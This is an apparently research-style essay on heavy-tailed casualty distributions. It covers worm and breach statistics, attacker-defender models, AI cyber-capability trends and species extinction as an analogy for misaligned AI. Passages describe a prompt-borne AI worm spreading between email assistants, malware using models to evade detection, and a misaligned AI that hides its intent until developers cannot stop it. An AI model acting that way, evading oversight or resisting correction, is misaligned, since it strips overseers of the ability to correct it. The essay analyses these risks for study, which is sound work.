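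Few deaths are attributed to worms, and the best-studied case, WannaCry, shows no sign of unattributed ones. The worm disrupted many hospitals in England. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day than usual but had no difference in mortality. The disruption lasted only about a week, and a comparison of total deaths could miss a small number of extra ones. We also can't infer from this case what would happen if an attacker targeted hospitals, water or power and tried to keep them from recovering. Loss data for worms therefore can't be used to estimate a casualty tail, and neither can the larger body of data on stolen records.

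### Heavy tails and an upper limit that failed

Researchers have studied data breaches more than worms because organisations often have to report how many personal records they lost. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 breaches from 2000 to 2008. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. This tail is about as heavy as the one for war deaths and much heavier than the one for terrorist attacks. The exponent was similar for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical organisations.

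Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, had more data and reached a different conclusion about the largest events. They studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between 2007 and 2015 and found that the tail had become heavier, with α falling from 0.57 to 0.37. But they also estimated that no breach could exceed about 200 million records, a limit they expected to rise by half over the next five years. The idea of a limit is sound, because an attacker can't steal more records than an organisation holds. The statistical evidence also looked strong, because the largest recorded breaches clustered just below the estimated limit.

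The estimated limit was too low even for the years they had studied. In 2013 attackers stole data on all 3 billion Yahoo accounts, about 15 times the estimated maximum, but Yahoo did not disclose the full number until 2017. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) includes a breach of this size in its updated data. The real limit was the size of the largest database, which the reported breaches understated. A casualty ceiling estimated from the worst attacks so far could be too low for the same reason.

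Wheatley and colleagues found that the tail was getting heavier, but Edwards and colleagues argued in 2016 that it was not.

The cost of breaches can have a very different tail from the number of records stolen. Suppose the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power s. A cost above y then requires more than y^(1/s) records, so the tail exponent for cost is α/s, where α is the exponent for records. Two studies that Wheatley and colleagues cite put s at 0.76 for moderate breaches and 0.3 for a sample that includes larger ones. With α = 0.37, the exponent for cost is 0.49 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The average cost is therefore infinite in the first case, unless something truncates the tail, and finite in the second, even though the distribution of records is the same. We therefore can't use an exponent for infected machines or stolen records as the exponent for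 deaths unless we know how deaths grow with the size of the attack.

Henderson and colleagues studied incidents that hit several organisations at once, which are closer to worms. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 of these incidents. The number of victims had a density exponent of 1.74, so α is 0.74 and incidents ten times larger are 5.5 times rarer. A log-normal distribution and a power law with a cutoff fitted slightly better, but not by enough to rule out the plain power law. The largest incident in the data was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an incident a hundred times larger, costing perhaps $200 billion, would happen about every 206 years.

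That figure makes the event look rarer than their calculations imply. They fitted the curve to 10,000 resampled sets of incidents and averaged the waiting times, so samples with very long waits dominate the average. If one sample gives a yearly chance of 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000, the average wait is 505 years, but the average chance is about 1 in 20. The standard deviation of the waiting time was 621 years, three times the average, so the effect is probably large. However, a log-normal tail or a cutoff would make the event rarer.

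Henderson and colleagues think feedback may also limit the worst losses. For example, as news of NotPetya spread, companies it had not reached began switching off their computers. This works against an attack that takes hours, but Slammer spread too fast for companies to respond this way.

### Worms in software packages, and malware that uses language models

Recent worms have spread through packages of ready-made code that developers publish for one another. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud appeared in npm, the main collection of packages for the programming language JavaScript. It stole login details from developers' computers and used them to publish infected versions of the developers' own packages, which other people then installed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it affected more than 500 packages. A second version in November exposed stolen login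 details in more than 25,000 code repositories. It could also delete a user's files if it failed to steal anything.

The logistic model fits these worms poorly because they spread along the links between developers and the packages they use, rather than choosing victims at random. A popular package is a hub, like the most connected nodes in the networks that Albert and colleagues studied, and an infected version can reach thousands of users at once. But npm's central position also helps defenders, since its operator can withdraw an infected package from everyone.

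Malware that uses language models is a separate development, and early reports of it need careful reading. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first ransomware to run on AI, but it turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. Ukraine's computer emergency team described a real case in July 2025, in which malware that it linked to a Russian group used an online language model to write commands for collecting files. In November 2025 Google described an experimental program that used a model to rewrite its own code to avoid detection. Google judged that the program could not yet break into a victim's network.

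None of those three programs relied on a model to spread. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a worm that did, described in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, but only in a test environment. It spread between AI email assistants through the text of the messages. Models have improved since all of these cases.

An ordinary worm that exploits one weakness stops spreading once it has infected every machine with that weakness. A language model could raise this limit by helping the worm find more weaknesses. If 1% of machines have the first weakness, and the model helps find ten more, all of them equally common and independent, the worm could reach about 10% of machines. In the logistic model, infecting this tenfold larger population would take only three or four more doublings.

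Carrying a language model would also slow the worm down. Slammer fit in a single 404-byte message. A 10-gigabyte language model is about 25 million times larger, so each copy would take much longer to send and would run only on machines with enough memory. A worm that used a company's model over the Internet could stay small, but the company could notice and cut off its access.

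## How defenders adapt and cut off the largest attacks

Defenders can cut off the tail of the casualty distribution by making the largest attacks fail, provided attackers have no equally destructive alternative. A fall in one kind of attack doesn't prove that defenders have succeeded, because attackers who find one target protected may strike another.

### A game with two targets

Suppose an attacker can strike one of two targets. Success is worth 100 to the attacker at the first target and 50 at the second, and attacks on unprotected targets always succeed. If the defender halves the chance of success at the first target, the most the attacker can expect to gain falls from 100 to 50. Further spending on the first target alone doesn't lower this, because the attacker can still get 50 by striking the second. To lower it to 25, the defender has to cut the chance of success to 25% at the first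 target and 50% at the second.

To hold the attacker below a given level of damage, the defender must protect every target worth more than that level. In the earlier Pareto example, with 1,000 targets and α = 1.5, the most damaging target is typically worth 100. Holding the attacker to 50 means protecting about 3 targets, compared with about 32 for a limit of 10 and about 190 for a limit of 3. With a heavy tail, the defender can therefore prevent the very worst attacks by protecting fairly few targets, if it knows which ones matter most.

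These figures are averages, which can hide a change in the tail. Suppose an attacker who wants as many deaths as possible has one plan that is certain to kill 100 people and another with a 0.5% chance of killing 10,000. The first plan has an expected toll of 100 deaths and the second 50, so the attacker chooses the first. If new defences cut the first plan's chance of success to 40%, its expected toll drops to 40 and the attacker switches to the second. Expected deaths fall from 100 to 50, but the chance of 10,000 deaths rises from zero to 0.5%. Defences against ordinary attacks can therefore save lives on average and still make the casualty tail heavier.

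### Attackers who change their effort

Attackers can also respond to a defence by trying harder. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models a defender who divides money between the two dangers. In the model, terrorists adjust their effort when they see the defences.

In one of their examples, the chance that an attack damages a target is

a / (10 (a + d + 1))

where a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's spending against terrorism, and the 1 stands for the security the target has anyway. The attacker gains u from the damage and pays 1 for each unit of effort. Its best choice of effort is √(u(d + 1)/10) − (d + 1), or zero if that is negative. The table gives the results for u = 500.

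| Defender's spending | Attacker's effort | Chance of damage | Chance if effort had stayed at 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 24 | 10.4 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

When the defender spends a moderate amount, the attacker doubles its effort, so the defender gets less protection than the last column suggests. Heavier spending makes attacking less worthwhile, and the attacker gives up when the defender spends 49.

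Zhuang and Bier also find that the defender generally does better by investing first and letting the attacker see the result. In their model, secret spending can't deter anyone, because if the attacker were sure not to attack, the defender would save the money, and attacking would be worthwhile again.

AI could change this result by lowering the attacker's cost of effort. If each unit of effort cost the attacker a tenth as much, a defender who spent 49 would no longer deter the attack and would face a 6.8% chance of damage. The defender would have to spend 499 to stop the attack altogether.

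More targets also weaken the defence. In another example, the attacker puts effort into attacking a single target, and the defender spends money protecting it against terrorism. When Zhuang and Bier add a second target worth 30 times as much to the attacker, the attacker ignores the first, and the defender protects it only against natural disasters. They conclude that hardening large numbers of targets works poorly, and that the US Department of Homeland Security may have put too much emphasis on terrorism. They don't extend this criticism to intelligence or border security, which can protect many targets at once.

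### Attackers who want something different

An attacker may rank targets by something other than the number of people who would die. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) assumes that the attacker knows what each target is worth to it, while the defender has to guess. The attacker strikes the target with the highest value multiplied by chance of success.

Suppose terrorists value a famous monument at 100 for the publicity and a railway station at 60. A successful attack would kill 20 people at the monument and 200 at the station. The station is unprotected, so an attack there is certain to succeed.

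| Chance of success at the monument | Monument's value to the attacker | Station's value to the attacker | Target chosen | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 60 | Monument | 20 |
| 65% | 65 | 60 | Monument | 13 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | Station | 200 |

Protecting the monument saves lives up to a point, but beyond that the attacker switches to the station. Bier calls a target protected past this point "too secure", and suggests that occasional small attacks could even be a sign of a successful defence.

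An adversary that sought only to maximize deaths would have attacked the station from the start. Protecting the monument couldn't push it towards a deadlier attack, because it would already have chosen the one with the most expected deaths. This kind of displacement is a danger with attackers who want something besides killing, as most human terrorists do.

Bier also imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but costs so much that only those over 100 storeys get it. If attackers then turn to buildings of 99 storeys, the technology benefits the owners of the tallest buildings but does little for society. In her model, when there are many similar targets, the chance of an attack on any one is so small that the best choice is to protect none of them individually.

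In such cases she thinks it may work better to raise the attacker's opportunity cost, meaning whatever it gives up or suffers by attacking. Foreign aid and the threat of retaliation can both do this. An indifferent optimizer would have other uses for its resources, so defenders might deter it by making an attack a worse use of them. An optimizing adversary wants only damage, so it would always attack something unless it was saving its resources for a larger attack.

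### Metal detectors and cockpit doors

Airline hijacking is the best-studied case of displacement. American airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) reports the economist William Landes's estimate that there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 without compulsory screening and with no rise in the chance of arrest. Eleven took place in those years.

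Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes the switch from hijackings to other complex attacks as one for one, so the total number of incidents didn't fall.

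The attacks that replaced the blocked ones could be worse. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that kidnappings in the 1970s had more casualties than hijackings. After the United States fortified its embassies, attackers struck embassy grounds less often and diplomats elsewhere more often. Hijackings also rose again for a few years from 1978, partly because hijackers had found weapons that the detectors missed.

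Dugan and her co-authors' results don't fit this account well. They had data on 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003, and the data were most complete for those before 1986. The countermeasures they examined significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists. If the detectors didn't stop terrorists from hijacking planes, they can't have pushed many terrorists into kidnapping.

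The studies may conflict partly because they define terrorism differently. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler count an asylum seeker diverting an American flight to Cuba as transnational terrorism, while Dugan and colleagues treat hijackers who wanted to go to Cuba as a separate group. Asylum seekers are unlikely to have turned to kidnapping when they could no longer hijack planes, so some of the rise in kidnapping probably had other causes. But there may also have been too few terrorist hijackings for a real effect to reach statistical significance.

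Better security may have prevented some hijackings without displacing them, because successful hijackings encouraged imitators. Dugan and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Holden, which found that each successful hijacking for extortion in the United States led to an average of two more attempts. At that rate, hijackings would multiply if more than half succeeded and die out if fewer did.

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 got past a screening system that was 28 years old. They also relied on crews and passengers expecting to be held hostage. Afterwards the United States required airliners to have reinforced, locked cockpit doors, and no hijacker has since flown a captured airliner into a building. The doors came closer than the metal detectors to truncating the casualty tail, because a hijacker could still threaten the people in the cabin but could no longer easily use the plane to kill thousands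 of people on the ground.

There is little evidence that the cockpit doors work, because attackers had used airliners in this way on only one day. Terrorists also kept trying to attack aviation, beginning with a failed shoe bomb in December 2001. The doors created a new danger as well. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

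### What truncation requires

If attackers can still do similar damage another way, a defense has displaced their attacks rather than truncated the casualty tail. To keep the tail truncated, defenders must survive each attack, learn from it, and close off the method before attackers develop something worse.

Suppose attackers' abilities double every T months, and defences are always designed for what attackers could do L months ago. Attackers' abilities are then 2^(L/T) times what the defences can handle. If defenders take a year to respond and abilities double every two years, that ratio is 1.4. If abilities double every four months instead, the ratio is 8.

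Research on insurgencies offers some evidence about this race. *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011), by Johnson and colleagues, studies the intervals between days on which insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan killed coalition soldiers. If τ₁ is the first interval, the nth is roughly

τₙ = τ₁ n^(−b)

With a first interval of 100 days and b = 0.5, the tenth interval is about 32 days and the hundredth is 10 days. Johnson and colleagues explain the pattern as a race in which attacks come faster as the insurgents pull further ahead. If b is zero, the intervals stay the same, and if b is negative, they grow longer.

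In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) offer a simpler explanation for similar curves, in which a group with more fighters attacks more often. They found no such relationship between a group's size and the severity of its attacks. Under either explanation, the curves describe how often insurgents kill, not how many people they kill at a time, so we can't use them to determine whether defenders truncated the casualty tail.

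Defenders have the best chance of learning in time when attackers start small. Suppose a new method could kill 1,000 people, but attackers first use it in attacks that kill 10 each. If defenders find a remedy after the third attack, 30 people die. An attacker who waits until the method works at full scale kills 1,000 before anyone starts looking for a remedy. Both attackers had the same capability limit, but a record made up only of attackers who start small would suggest a much lower casualty ceiling.

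Speed can have the same effect. On 11 September, people on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought the hijackers. Their plane crashed in Pennsylvania about an hour and a quarter after the first one hit New York. Defenders had learned within a morning, but the other three planes had already hit their targets. Zhuang and Bier suggest that the terrorists may have attacked several targets together because they were willing to gamble on very large damage. Simultaneous attacks also give defenders less time to learn from the first one. The Slammer worm infected most vulnerable machines within ten minutes, which left defenders almost no time to adapt.

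A large enough first strike might also destroy the organisations that would respond to it. Defenders who lose their government, communications and hospitals may still understand what happened, but they can't do much about it. Learning from smaller attacks doesn't guarantee that a society would survive one far larger than any before.

Developers of a misaligned AI could retrain it or switch it off, an advantage most defenders lack. But they would first have to notice the problem, and a system that waited to attack until they could no longer stop it would give them no small failures to learn from.

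### What happens when both sides invest more

AI could help attackers and defenders at the same time. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when both sides increase their investment, attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later.

Their model of cyberattacks concerns flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. The attacker and the defender each search a system that has N flaws, and each finds a random selection. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the expected number of usable flaws is

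A × (N − D) / N

The table gives this number for a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker searches twice as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides invest little, they rarely find the same flaws, so better tools give the attacker more flaws to use. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, their discoveries overlap so much that better tools leave the attacker with fewer. If the defender finds every flaw, the attacker has none to use.

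The average number of usable flaws can make the defender look safer than it is. When each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has about one usable flaw on average, and a 99% chance of having exactly one. If a single flaw is enough for a catastrophic attack, the defender is protected only once it has found all 100.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. When both armies are small, an attacker can concentrate its troops at a gap in the line, but when both are large enough, the defender can hold the whole front. They doubt that the pattern holds for missiles. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one missile, an average of 2 missiles get through when 10 are fired against 10 interceptors, and 200 get through when 1,000 are fired against 1,000.

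Their software model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the contest and that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides use similar AI tools and so find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table suggests. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders can find them, the defender may never reach the results at the bottom of the table.

The model also has only one round and leaves out any advantage from striking first. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds would usually leave the pattern unchanged, but they had not explored this in depth. These omissions matter for casualty tails because a defender who would eventually find every flaw may not survive long enough to do so.

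### How fast AI's cyber abilities are growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The main figure is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

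In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

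The measurements are rough for the longest tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they no longer measure its limit. Experts estimated most of the completion times. AISI also capped the amount of text each model could process per task, which makes the results comparable but understates what the models can do. Leaving out any single model from the February estimate still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

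AISI also tests models on ranges, which are simulated company networks where an attack takes many steps. In one 32-step range, Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The networks in these tests were small and had no active defenders, and the models were given initial access. In Zhuang and Bier's terms, the defender spent almost nothing. The results show that models can carry out a long attack on their own, but not how often they would succeed against defenders who noticed and responded. AISI plans to add active defences to its test networks, which would provide better evidence on whether defenders can cut off the largest attacks.

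If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, a defender who took a year to respond would face models able to complete tasks nearly six times as long as those its defences were built for. But a model that can complete longer tasks won't necessarily do proportionally more harm.

AI is improving defence as well. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, but it gives no figures for repairs. In the 2025 final of a contest held by DARPA, a US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but these systems found 11 that they didn't repair.

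### Who gains from AI

Attackers could gain in the near term because they need only one way in and finding a flaw is quicker than getting a repair onto every machine. Some owners install repairs late or never. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argues that defenders' searches do little to reduce the number of flaws attackers can use, because attackers are unlikely to have found the ones that defenders repair. This is the case in the top row of the table, where the two sides' discoveries barely overlap.

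Defenders may have an advantage because they can search their own software before they release it, and companies can give them powerful models before anyone else. Garfinkel and Dafoe think AI tools would decisively favour defence in the long run if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared. They think the short-run effect is unclear, because greater investment favours attackers while more overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find favours defenders.

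*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between attack and defence. It accepts that the lack of a long-run trend in death rates from conflict is interesting, but rejects the inference some people draw from it, that the balance rarely changes. Attack could become much easier without more people dying if governments feared retaliation or had less reason to fight. These restraints might not apply to an AI attacker.

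Both sides of the argument could be right about different systems. Large software companies can afford to search for flaws constantly and send out fixes within days, so they may be the first to find nearly every flaw. Hospitals, water companies and power networks often depend on old equipment that is difficult to update, and attacks on them are more likely to kill people. AI could therefore make most software safer while these systems become easier to attack. The casualty tail could then grow heavier even as the total number of successful attacks fell.

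## Harm from agents that pursue other goals: the case of species extinctions

People have driven hundreds of species extinct, usually without meaning to, while seeking food, land or money. A misaligned AI could harm people in the same way if it needed something they depend on, even if its goal had nothing to do with them.

### What happens to things an objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that when a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some variables, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be disastrous even though the system has done exactly what its objective required.

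Suppose an AI controls 100 units of land, and its only goal is to run as many computers as possible. Each unit can either hold computers or grow food for a million people. Sixty million people live on the land, and 80 units grow food at the start.

| Land for computers | Land for food | Deaths from hunger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 | 30 million |
| 100 | 0 | 60 million |

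Converting the first 20 units of farmland into computers kills no one, because the farms were growing more food than people needed, and the inhabitants might welcome the extra computers. After that, every unit the AI converts starves a million people. It has no reason to stop, because its goal gives their deaths no weight. An optimizing adversary that wanted everyone dead would clear the same farms.

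An AI that cares a little about people might save only a few of them. Suppose the AI instead maximizes ln(c) + w ln(f), where c is the land for computers, f is the land for food and w is the weight on food. It does best when f/c equals w. With w = 0.01, it leaves about 1 unit of farmland, and 59 million people die. To save everyone, w must be at least 1.5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of Russell's point. In their model, people care about several features of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. All the features draw on limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The AI's score rises with each feature it counts, and the AI raises that score as close to the maximum as it can. By their first theorem, if the world then settles into a final state, every omitted feature has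 fallen to its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise its score further.

Their second theorem gives the conditions under which people can end up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Choosing carefully which features to include doesn't prevent this if designers leave any out.

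Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only the first two. The total value is the sum of the four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the total is 16. As the AI raises the first two evenly, the total climbs to 20, when all four equal 5. Anyone who checked at that point would conclude that the AI was working well, but the total then falls to about 14, when the last two reach zero.

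The loss in this example is modest because the AI gains nothing by pushing a feature below zero. The number of living people can't fall below zero either, so the first theorem matters more than the second for a casualty tail. If human survival is one of the omitted features and the assumptions hold, no people remain in the final state.

Those assumptions may not hold for a real AI. An AI that could put its computers in a desert wouldn't need farmland until it ran out of desert. One that wanted only 40 units of computers would stop before anyone starved. The basic model also leaves out anyone who might resist. The theorems show what follows from an unlimited goal if nobody interferes, but they don't establish whether AI systems will have such goals.

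An objective can also be wrong because it rewards something that people want only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal brings a large reward followed by a long wait. Suppose that reward is 100 and an agent that pursues the goal averages 1 per step. If the objective mistakenly gives a reward of 5 for each step at an intermediate stage, the agent does best by staying there forever. For an AI, that stage might be acquiring money or computing power, and a small error in the objective would be enough to keep it acquiring them.

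### How hunting and farming wiped out species

In 1741, the naturalist Georg Steller described a huge, slow sea mammal in the North Pacific, now called Steller's sea cow. Fur hunters soon followed, looking mainly for sea otters, and killed sea cows for meat. The last reported killing was in 1768, 27 years after Steller's description.

Hunting for profit often limits itself, because rare animals cost more to find. Suppose it costs $1 to catch an animal when there are 1,000 of them, the cost doubles each time their number halves, and each carcass is worth $10. Hunting stops being profitable when 100 are left. This limit didn't protect the sea cow, because the crews had come for fur and could kill any sea cow they met at little extra cost, however few remained.

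The passenger pigeon was far more numerous, with billions living in North America in the early nineteenth century. The last known bird died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. Hunters sold the meat to growing cities, using the telegraph to learn where flocks were nesting and the railways to ship the carcasses. Settlers were also clearing the forests where the birds fed. The trade would have earned more in the long run if the flocks had survived, but each hunter kept all the profit from the birds he shot and bore almost none of the loss when the flocks shrank.

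Most predators don't wipe out their prey. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt gives two reasons. Prey evolve defences as predators improve, and when prey become rare, the predators starve and the prey recover. A predator usually causes extinction only if its prey haven't adapted to it and it can eat something else when they become scarce. Humans met both conditions as they spread around the world. They could eat many kinds of plants and animals, hunted in coordinated groups, and used tools to kill prey and change the landscape. Large mammals fared best in Africa, where they had evolved alongside humans.

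Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, most of the large mammals in the Americas and Australia disappeared. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky, who hold humans mainly responsible but think climate change affected the timing and perhaps the scale. He puts the worldwide loss at 34% of all mammals, compared with the 4% expected over 40,000 years at the usual extinction rate. The 34% must refer to larger mammals, since rodents and bats make up most mammal species and few of them died out. Large mammals like us therefore fared worse than mammals in general.

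Direct killing is now a smaller threat than habitat loss. Steinhardt grouped endangered species from a 2010 survey by the main cause of danger and counted about 360 for habitat destruction, 250 for invasive species and disease, 130 for hunting and fishing, and 40 for climate, pollution and natural disasters. So people were targeting the animals in only about one case in six, and they generally wanted to use them rather than get rid of them.

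### How fast species are disappearing

Extinctions also happen without humans. Steinhardt puts the background rate from fossils at about one extinction per species per million years, or one species in 2,000 over 500 years. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that, by some estimates, species are now disappearing at up to a thousand times that rate.

The biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens challenged the most alarming extinction forecasts in 2025. They studied 912 extinctions from the past 500 years, along with data on almost 2 million species, and found that extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have declined since (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*).

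How these losses compare with the background rate depends heavily on the number of species we divide by.

| Estimate of losses over 500 years | Share of species lost | Multiple of the background rate |
|---|---|---|
| 912 known extinctions among 2 million species | 0.046% | 0.9 |
| 912 known extinctions among the 163,000 species with an assessed threat level | 0.56% | 11 |
| "A few percent", which Steinhardt takes from a 2011 review (here 2%) | 2% | 40 |

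The first row would mean that humans have had no effect, which can't be right. Most of those 2 million species are insects and plants that nobody monitors closely, so many could have vanished unnoticed. The second row has a different bias, because the assessed species aren't a random sample. The background rate is uncertain too, and estimates for a single group of species differ by a factor of four or more. Discover adds that estimates of the number of species on Earth run from two million to three trillion, and that species thought extinct sometimes turn up again. Scientists rediscovered the Lord Howe stick insect in 2001, for example, after nearly a century without a sighting.

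The disagreement is mostly about future extinctions. Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* cites Wiens's description of the five known mass extinctions, each of which eliminated at least 75% of species. All the estimates in the table are far below that. Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, who argue that a sixth mass extinction is under way, told CNN in a report carried by KVIA that species and genera are disappearing faster than at any other time in the last million years. Both claims could be true, since extinctions at a rate far above the background would still take centuries to eliminate three-quarters of all species. The Spectator (2025) reports that another critic, Robert Cowie, objected that playing down a mass extinction helps people who would let it happen. His objection is a reason to present the evidence carefully, but it doesn't change the evidence itself.

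Saban and Wiens also object to extrapolating from past extinctions, because the causes have changed. Extrapolating a casualty tail to AI is doubtful for much the same reason. Most past extinctions were on islands, where rats, pigs, goats and other introduced animals ate or outcompeted native species. Most threatened species today live on continents and are losing their habitat. The old record is therefore a poor guide to which groups are now in danger. The new causes could prove milder or worse than the old ones.

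Wiens credits conservation with part of the decline in extinctions. The most vulnerable island species may also have died out early, leaving fewer species that were easy to wipe out. If so, part of the decline would reflect those earlier losses rather than more careful behaviour.

### What happened when people tried to eradicate something

Deliberate eradication has proved difficult. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, and health workers spent the next decade vaccinating people and tracing cases across Africa, Asia and South America. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Rinderpest, a cattle disease, took longer. A vaccination campaign in the 1960s and 1970s nearly cleared it from Africa, but it came back in the 1980s after governments relaxed their efforts. International authorities did not declare it eradicated until 2011.

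Worldwide campaigns have tried to eradicate roughly eight diseases, and those two are the only successes. The campaign against malaria that began in 1955 eliminated the disease from many countries but failed to eradicate it.

Pests have been no easier to eradicate. In 1950 Australian scientists released a virus that killed most of the country's rabbits within a few years. The surviving rabbits were more resistant and milder strains of the virus spread, so the population recovered. The US government began a large spraying campaign against imported fire ants in 1957, but the ants now occupy far more of the country than they did then.

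A species that people set out to destroy everywhere is in much greater danger than an average one. Two of the eight eradication attempts succeeded, or 25%, while the 912 known extinctions are about one in 2,200 of the species studied. Unintended harm has still caused far more extinctions, because human activity affects nearly every species and people have tried to eradicate very few. Some cases fall in between. Tasmania's government paid a bounty for killing thylacines, marsupial predators that farmers blamed for attacking sheep, and the last known one died in 1936.

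The campaigns also had unusually hard targets. People try to eradicate pests and diseases because they flourish around humans despite existing efforts to control them. Species that were easier to wipe out, such as the sea cow, disappeared without a campaign. People would resemble both kinds of target. We reproduce slowly, like the large mammals that died out, but we are numerous, live almost everywhere and can change our behaviour within days.

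Intent matters most in determining whether the last survivors are killed. Eradicating smallpox took so much effort in the final stage because every remaining case had to be found. An indifferent optimizer that killed people because they threatened its plans would have no reason to hunt down scattered survivors who no longer posed a threat. It might kill billions and still leave more people alive than an optimizing adversary would. But if it killed people by taking over the land or changing the climate, scattered survivors would also lose their means of living, even if it never looked for them.

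### Species as a reference class for AI

Steinhardt uses past extinctions as a reference class for AI, meaning a set of similar past cases to forecast from. He finds that AI systems, like the causes of those extinctions, can copy themselves and adapt quickly, that people have no evolved defences against them, and that developers could probably train them to coordinate in much larger groups than humans can. Based on the historical rate, he estimates a 5% chance that some catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years, and he personally expects AI to add another 10 percentage points.

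AI still depends on human workers, though it may not always, so it doesn't yet meet the second of his conditions for a predator that wipes out its prey.

Freitas-Groff quantified the analogy in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every area, and averaged several estimates within each class. The table shows three of the classes.

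| Reference class | What the figure measures | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species it drives extinct | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |

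The arithmetic mean for species is about 1,200 times the one for known threats, so the forecast depends largely on the choice of reference class. The known threats include a power-law extrapolation for biological attacks. Someone who started from the human record of such attacks would therefore worry much less about AI than someone who started from the extinctions of large mammals.

The result also depends on the averaging method. The estimates for species range from 0 to 67%, the highest being for losses among large animals after humans arrived. A value that high strongly affects an arithmetic mean, whereas a geometric mean is more sensitive to low values. For example, the arithmetic mean of 67% and 0.01% is 34%, and their geometric mean is 0.8%.

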